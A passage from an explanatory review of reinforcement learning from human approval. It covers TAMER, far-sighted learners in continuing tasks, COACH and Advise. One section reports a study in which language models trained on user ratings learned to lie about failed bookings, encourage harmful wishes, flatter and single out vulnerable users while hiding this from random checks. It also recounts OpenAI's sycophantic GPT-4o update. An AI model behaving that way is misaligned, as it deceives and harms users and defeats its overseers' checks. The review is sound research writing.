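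These people thought of dogs as wanting rewards. In the first experiment, 92 per cent of participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which is roughly what the loop gives. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mean a reward as a comment that the last action was correct, and expect the learner to take it that way. TAMER also interprets approval like this.

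The dogs followed a script, however, so nobody could see their own feedback make the loop worse. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) therefore added experiments in which people taught programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs maximised reward and others interpreted it as a comment. People still tended strongly to use reward as a comment, which suggests that the problem in the maze was not just a lack of time to adapt.

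### Letting the task run on

A myopic learner such as TAMER avoids positive circuits, but its trainer has to approve of every step separately. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone looked for a way to let the learner look ahead without getting stuck in these circuits.

Knox and Stone's solution was to make the task continuing instead of episodic. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the flow of approval, which acts as a punishment for a learner that usually receives praise. In the continuing version, Kermitbot still went back to the start when it reached the water, but the algorithm treated this as one more step in an endless task, with the approval from the next trip still to come.

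In the earlier example, a robot that repeatedly walks to the goal earns 1 on every step forever, which is worth 100 when γ is 0.99. Circling is still worth 50, so finishing is now the better choice.

Changing the task from episodic to continuing works because it removes the effect of a trainer's general generosity. Suppose a strict trainer gives 0 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one. A robot that steps forward and back then averages −0.5 a step, so it does better by finishing. A generous trainer makes the same judgements but adds 1 to each reward, giving 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. In a continuing task, this adds 1/(1 − γ) to the return of every way of behaving, so the best one remains the best. In an episodic task, it adds more to the return of behaviour that lasts longer, and most to never finishing.

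A designer could also remove generosity by making all human reward negative, so that the robot always tries to finish as soon as possible. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every ending is good. A robot car can end a journey at its destination or in a ditch, and if every step is penalised, it will head for whichever is closer.

They repeated the maze experiment with the continuing task and more trainers, about 20 in each group. With γ at 0.9, 14 of 20 robots reached the water all five times. With γ at 0.99, 19 of 23 did, the highest rate of any group. With γ at 1, 12 of 23 did. Designers normally avoid that value in continuing tasks because any endless stream of positive reward then has an infinite return. None of the differences between groups was significant by the usual standard (the closest was between 0.99 and 1, with p = 0.057). Generous trainers no longer did worse.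 In the groups with γ up to 0.9, robots that received a higher proportion of praise tended to be more successful, as you would expect if people praise good behaviour.

Knox and Stone describe this as the first time people had consistently managed to train a far-sighted learner by reward alone. The prosthetic arm and Kermitbot both had a discount factor of 0.99, but the arm's time steps were 160 times shorter.

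### What the far-sighted robots had learned

Success rates were about the same for every γ below 1, so they are not a reason to prefer a robot that looks ahead. Knox and Stone found a reason by running two further tests on the robots that had reached the water five times.

First they started each robot in turn from ten cells that were not on the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. Robots with higher discount factors (γ) found the water more often, and 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 found it from all ten cells. This may be partly because the groups had different amounts of experience with these cells during training, which the experiment did not control.

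Then they blocked the usual route two cells short of the water, so that the robot had to find a way round.

| γ | Robots tested | Reached the water in under 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | Not stated | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

A myopic robot has learned only which moves its trainer approves of, and this is useless when one of those moves is no longer possible. A robot with γ at 0.99 has also learned that the cells near the water are valuable, because they lead to more approval, and it can use its map to look for another way there. Knox and Stone think such a robot could find better solutions than its trainer knows. Nine out of 19 is a modest start, though, especially for robots that already had a complete map of 30 cells.

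### Why looking ahead failed again in harder conditions

VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state many times a second. A real kitchen has far too many states for that, so most algorithms update only the states that the learner visits or could soon reach. Q-learning, which Sophie and the Nao used, updates the value of one action in one state per step.

Knox and Stone built a second version, aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible 40-step routes from the robot's current cell and updates only the cells along them. They compared the two versions in the continuing maze, with new trainers and γ set to 0.99.

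| | All cells updated | Nearby cells updated |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 22 | 19 |
| Average steps before first reaching the water | 93 | 272 |
| Median steps before first reaching the water | 70 | 250 |

The robots that updated only nearby cells also completed ten trips far less often (p = 0.0001). Knox and Stone again attribute this to the trainers' generosity. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and because most feedback is positive, the cells around the robot soon rise above 0 while distant ones do not. The robot therefore prefers familiar cells and updates their values even more. Its trainer cannot correct this by rewarding moves near the water, because the robot never goes there.

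The second version also made fewer updates, with a median of 589 per step in this group compared with 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference. The robot has four possible moves from each cell, so four times as many updates would let it search at most one step deeper in every direction.

Starting all the values high could remedy this by leading the robot to try unknown cells, but the robot would then ignore its trainer for a long time while it explored everything. The trainer might conclude that it cannot learn. Knox and Stone suggest starting from a modest estimate of average reward, which they had not yet tried.

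The result was similar in mountain car. Knox and Stone tested the 19 old reward models again on a continuing version of the task, and the cars did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards. At 0.99, a trip took 153 fewer steps on average. Even so, performance fell as γ rose beyond 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. This learner, too, updated only the states it passed through.

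In a last experiment, Knox and Stone put a black pit in the maze, closer to the start than the water, and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. As before, the robots that updated every cell did better when the task was continuing. But in the episodic version they did worse than the robots that updated only nearby cells (p = 0.04 for reaching the water ten times). Knox and Stone suspect that the robots that updated only nearby cells were weaker planners and so less able to find loops that earned approval. If so, a more capable learner is a disadvantage when what it maximises differs from what the trainer wants.

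Knox and Stone advise using myopic learning in present applications, because large tasks require local updates, and treating far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research topic. The evidence supports the first recommendation well for tasks with a goal, but it comes from one small maze and one driving problem, and they warn that different instructions, keys or algorithms might change the results.

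### When people approve of the wrong thing

In the maze, most of the trainers' individual judgements were sensible, but the learner failed because it added them up. A learner can also fail because people approve of behaviour that is bad for themselves, and then a low discount factor does not help. This now matters in practice to companies that run chatbots, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers cost nothing to collect and can serve as reward.

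In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such ratings. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to thousands of simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained it further on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, as good and bad examples, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

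| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked, although a hidden error had stopped it | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making that choice | To leave out the risks |
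| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The talks about personal problems had a single reply and a single rating, so the model had no future approval to add up. It learned to do harm because the immediate rating itself was misleading. People can also judge only what they see. In the booking setting, the user could not see the error message, so a lie looked the same as a success.

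Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the first setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them this encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone checking a random sample of its conversations would probably have found little wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change either.

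Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference to the harm, even when they were three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

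No person gave any of this reward. The researchers wrote instructions for simulated users who would reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what a model learns from such users, not how common they are. The researchers argue that a small minority would be enough, and the 2 per cent result supports them. The experiment is weaker evidence about how easily a model could identify vulnerable people in real life, because real users don't come with a description of their character. However, the effect remained when the descriptions no longer called these users gullible.

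A few months later, OpenAI had this kind of problem with real users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says one probable cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

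The raters were ordinary users, but the model did not learn from their approval alone. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a comparison without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

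The ratings also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. A test that measures approval cannot reveal that a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way. Knox and Stone had avoided this mistake by measuring how often the robot reached the water, regardless of how much reward it had collected.

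In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help where people come to regret advice that pleased them at first, but it may also bring back the difficulties of maximising future approval. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for maximising approval over long conversations improve. They tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but training at that length was too unstable for the result to be conclusive.

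## COACH: approval that depends on how well the learner already behaves

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people training a machine judge its actions against what it usually does, so the same action can earn praise early in training and silence or blame later. Parents similarly applaud a one-year-old's first steps but not a ten-year-old walking across the room. Such changing feedback would be a problem for TAMER, which learns a single prediction of approval for each action in each state.

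In earlier studies, trainers often gave less feedback as training went on. This suggested that their feedback depended on how well the learner already behaved, but tiredness could also explain the decline. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for stronger evidence, a case in which people praise or blame the same step depending on what the learner did before.

### The same step from three different dogs

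The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. They showed participants examples of all three and told them which kind of dog they had.

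Each participant watched three walks and used a slider to respond to every step, from a mild electric shock (−50) through doing nothing (0) to treats (50). The dog followed a script that the responses did not affect. Its first two walks were bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and its third was always alright. All three groups therefore saw the same first step in the third walk, but after different earlier behavior.

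| First two walks | Change in the third walk | Mean response to its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improved | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Got worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The group whose dog improved differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and responses varied a lot within each group. Still, tiredness can't explain the result, because everyone had already seen two walks.

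The researchers had told people how good the dog was, which may account for some of the effect. In ordinary training, people would have to judge this by watching the dog, and they seem able to. In the 2015 dog-training study by Ho and colleagues, people rated the dog's ability after each simulated day, and their ratings correlated strongly with the ability the researchers had programmed (0.93 on average).

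### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the benefit of taking that action compared with the average action. The formula is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of these returns over all the actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one.

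Suppose a learner has three actions worth 10, 8 and 2 in one state, and already behaves well in every other state, so that these values stay fixed. It takes its usual action 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. If it usually takes the third, its expected value V is 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 + 0.98 × 2, or 2.14, and the second action has an advantage of 8 − 2.14, or 5.86.

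| Learner's usual action | V | Advantage of the first action (worth 10) | Of the second (worth 8) | Of the third (worth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2.14 | 7.86 | 5.86 | −0.14 |
| Second | 7.96 | 2.04 | 0.04 | −5.96 |
| First | 9.90 | 0.10 | −1.90 | −7.90 |

The second action is worth 8 throughout. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would praise it strongly while the learner usually chose something worse, ignore it once the learner usually chose it, and punish it once the learner usually chose the best action.

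MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn to give feedback like this. They reward a good action less and less as the animal masters it, respond more strongly to large changes in its behavior than to small ones, and reward a partly correct action only until the animal can do better.

### From the advantage to a learning rule

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy directly, as Cobot's did. The derivation has four steps:

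1. The aim is to change the policy's weights, θ (theta), so that the expected return rises. Sutton and others showed in 1999 that the right direction in each state is Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a), summed over the actions. Here π(s, a) is the probability of action a, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest.
2. The learner can't try every action at once, and it takes common actions more often than rare ones. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this, so the update for the action it did take is ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a) / π(s, a).
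3. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and any amount common to all the actions cancels out. The update can therefore use the advantage in place of Q.
4. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic's prediction error serves as an estimate of the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's feedback, f, instead.

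The result is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The trainer replaces the critic, so the program doesn't have to predict returns. For a softmax policy, the update rule is the same as the simplest version of Cobot's, in which approval raises the weight for the action taken and lowers the others. What's new in COACH is that it treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. If feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges on a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve.

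This rule suits trainers who stop responding once they are satisfied, as Cobot's users may have done. When the learner always takes the best action, that action's advantage is 0. Feedback of 0 doesn't change the weights, so the learner keeps what it has learned when the trainer stops responding.

The rule also tolerates some extra praise. In every row of the table, the advantages average 0 when weighted by how often the learner takes each action, so a trainer who followed the formula exactly would give as much blame as praise. Real trainers praise more than they blame. It follows from step 3 that adding +1 to the feedback for every action in a state doesn't change the average update, though it makes individual updates more erratic. The extra praise would have to go to every action, including those that would otherwise get no feedback.

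### When the feedback doesn't match the algorithm

Q-learning's convergence proofs require the reward for an action in a given state to have a fixed average. In the example, the reward for the best action is 7.86 while the learner rarely takes it and 0.10 once the learner usually does.

TAMER has trouble with this too. Suppose early praise has taught it to predict approval of 7.86 for the first action and 5.86 for the second. It takes the first action regularly, and the trainer's approval drops to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the new prediction is 7.86 + 0.3 × (0.1 − 7.86), or 5.53. This is below 5.86, so the learner goes back to the second-best action even though the trainer's response was still slightly positive.

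MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three algorithms in a simulated 8-by-5 grid, where a row of forbidden squares lay between the start and the goal. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback from the program | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first; learned once it could credit earlier steps |
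| Action: as above, plus 1 for each right step | Failed because of positive circuits | Best | Nearly as good |
| Improvement: the advantage of each step | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 trips | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

No person took part. For the third kind of feedback, the program calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, which a human trainer can only estimate by watching. Unsurprisingly, each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for. More usefully, COACH also worked with the other two kinds, although it needed a different setting for one of them.

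The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers measured only the number of steps to the goal, and the shortest route runs through the forbidden squares. Also, TAMER normally subtracts its old prediction from the feedback before multiplying by α, but the update printed in the paper adds α times the feedback to the old prediction without that subtraction. If this is not a misprint, they tested a learner that adds up feedback, and its failures are weak evidence about TAMER.

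### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The researchers then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far |
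| Ball following | Go to the ball |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder |

The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer pressed buttons on a Wii game controller to give +1, +4 or −1, and the software matched each press with what the robot was doing 0.2 seconds earlier. An eligibility trace, like the one in the prosthetic arm, gave earlier steps a share of the credit. For +1 and −1, this share halved in less than half a second. For +4, it faded so slowly that a step a minute earlier still got 83 per cent as much credit.

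With the slow trace, the trainer could use another technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived. This rewarded the whole approach, and afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

The robot learned each of the five behaviours in less than two minutes, including checking time. With TAMER, it learned only the first three and tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones. The researchers reproduced this forgetting on purpose. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single +1. It then drove forward, because the +1 was small compared with the earlier rewards and so lowered the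 predicted reward for staying still.

All of the robot's reward came from a person, but that person was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. The case therefore shows that COACH works for an expert who gives the kind of feedback it is meant for. The paper describes the behaviours but includes no measurements of them and reports no repeated runs. The robot also used a variant of the update rule that the convergence result doesn't strictly cover.

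The comparison with TAMER mixes the effects of two differences. TAMER forgot because it treats feedback as a fixed quantity to predict, but it failed with the lure because it had no long trace. Long traces could also bring back positive circuits, because a learner that credits feedback to everything it did in the past few minutes is in effect adding up future approval again. The trainer here used the long trace only for the special +4 reward.

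*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) criticises COACH for leaving out the discount factor. It presents a revised version, E-COACH, and proves that E-COACH converges whether the trainer rewards desirable states, says whether each action was right, or gives feedback that matches the advantage. This matters because a designer can't know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give.

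### Approval as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had already proposed a different interpretation. (MacGlashan and colleagues also use the term "policy shaping", but for the trainer's habit of rewarding half-right actions for a while.) In their algorithm, Advise, approval and disapproval are labels that mean "right" and "wrong", and some of the labels are mistakes. The probability that an action is right is

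P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Here Δ (delta) is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the probability that any one label is correct. With C at 0.7, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels she gives.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those of a second policy, learned from programmed reward. Suppose that policy gives 0.4 to one action and 0.6 to another, and the trainer has twice called the first one right and said nothing about the second. The products are 0.4 × 0.84 and 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.34 and 0.30, so the learner is now slightly more likely to choose the first. Approval never enters the return, so the learner can't increase its return by going in circles to collect approval.

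Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, against three methods that turn feedback into a number. Advise had the best average in six of eight tests, and its lead was largest when feedback was frequent and always correct. But a program gave all of the feedback, and the learner also received the game's points, so the experiment did not test non-expert human teachers or learning from approval and disapproval alone.

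*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* reports a test in which 26 volunteers from a university campus watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they pressed neither key for 30 per cent of the actions, so the researchers also tested what silence meant. Everyone first judged two videos without any instruction about silence. Half then judged mirror images of the same videos after hearing that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the other half after hearing that he would take it as disapproval.

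The learner used these judgements while it played 1,000 games, together with the game's points.

| Source of the judgements | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

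People did better than the program because they accepted any sensible move, while the program marked a move as wrong if it differed from its own plan. Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful, even though everyone had seen the same actions before.

The researchers also varied how the learner interpreted silence. It did better when it counted silence as "good", even with feedback from people who had used silence to mean "bad". This may be mostly because the experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves, and played better than chance. When the researchers ignored people's judgements and gave every action in the videos the same label, the learner did better with "good" than with "bad".

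COACH treats silence from any trainer as a sign that nothing needs to change. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) proposed that a learner could instead infer what silence means from each trainer's habits. Suppose a trainer praises 30 per cent of right actions and punishes 80 per cent of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally likely beforehand, an action she ignores has a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78, of being right. If she instead praised 80 per cent of right actions and punished 30 per cent of wrong ones, the probability would be 0.22.

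### Reward as a message

Mark Ho, who co-wrote the COACH paper, has also studied how people teach with reward outside robotics. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note that psychologists have often assumed that reward and punishment work through the same mechanisms people and animals use to learn from the world in general. The dog-training experiments in the previous section instead support the view that a reward is a message the learner has to interpret.

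Ho and colleagues (2019) turned this view into a learning program. It starts with a list of every policy the teacher might want, 2,592 in their small garden. After each reward or punishment, it raises the probability of the policies that would explain the teacher's response and lowers the probability of the others. Advise works similarly but considers each state separately.

In three studies with 180 people each, every participant taught one of six programs for ten simulated days. Two programs treated feedback as a message, and the other four maximised reward. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the garden path, but only the programs that treated feedback as a message reliably learned to go into the house. The others kept going back for more praise, and their teachers did not praise them less. In all three studies, the reward-maximising programs that could plan ahead were harder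 to teach than those that learned by trial and error. Results were similar in the third study, where the learner was a simulated four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether people use treats and shocks differently from words. One group of 40 could give only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 could only scold or praise. In the first group 36 people gave feedback containing at least one loop that earned net reward, and in the second 35 did, so people seem to have used even a biscuit as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found something similar in *Punishment*. People expected a punishment that left the offender no worse off, but carried a clear message, to work as well as one that did harm.

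### Where the interpretations disagree

If feedback is a fixed judgment of an action (a score to predict in TAMER, a label in Advise), it should not depend on what the learner did before, but if it matches the advantage, it should. These predictions can be compared with what people did in the two dog studies. The first three rows below use MacGlashan and colleagues' scale from −50 to 50, and the last uses Ho and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1.

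| What the learner does | Fixed verdict | Advantage | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves from bad to mediocre | The same in all three cases | Praise | 9.8 |
| Stays mediocre | The same in all three cases | About 0 | −18.3 |
| Falls from good to mediocre | The same in all three cases | Blame | −10.8 |
| Behaves perfectly for seven days | Steady praise | Praise falls to 0 | Praise falls to 0.43 |

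The first row is strong evidence against a fixed verdict, because people praised a step that they otherwise punished. The second row doesn't fit the advantage, since a dog that always takes the same step is doing no worse than usual. People also didn't punish the dog that had got worse any more than the one that had stayed the same. They may have been comparing the dog both with its own past and with the behaviour they wanted. Or those whose dog stayed mediocre may have lost patience after it had ignored them for two walks.

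The last row comes from an experiment in which 41 people taught a dog for 13 simulated days. They praised correct steps less and less, by about 0.05 a day, but were still praising them after a week of perfect walks. This result lies between the two predictions, and boredom could also explain part of the decline. Ho and colleagues had acknowledged in 2015 that their theory, in which a reward just means "correct", did not explain why praise falls. They later suggested that what a reward means could depend on how competent the teacher thinks the learner is. They cite earlier psychological research in which people who believed that a teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one.

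The evidence is clearest against treating approval as ordinary reward to maximise, which failed with hundreds of people in Ho and colleagues' studies. There is weaker evidence about what should replace that approach. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants trained a dog that couldn't learn, and an expert trained their robot. Ho and colleagues compared programs that treat approval as a message only with programs that maximise it as reward. None of these experiments had non-experts teach the same task to COACH, TAMER and Advise, so they don't show which interpretation works best for such teachers.

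Recent work uses these ideas more than it tests them. *Pref-GUIDE* suggests that people may reward mere attempts early on and later expect results. It found that in the longer tasks people had scored similar stretches of recorded behaviour quite differently. Feedback that depends on the learner's policy could produce this pattern, but so could careless scoring, and the study did not vary the learner's ability while keeping its actions the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, cites the 2017 study as having shown that feedback depends on the policy. It extends the idea to automatic signals that measure a learner's progress, and classes these, too, as closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

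*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise, which counts all of a trainer's labels for an action equally, however old they are. If people praise a mediocre action because it improves on what the learner did before, that praise will still count in the action's favour after the learner has found something better.
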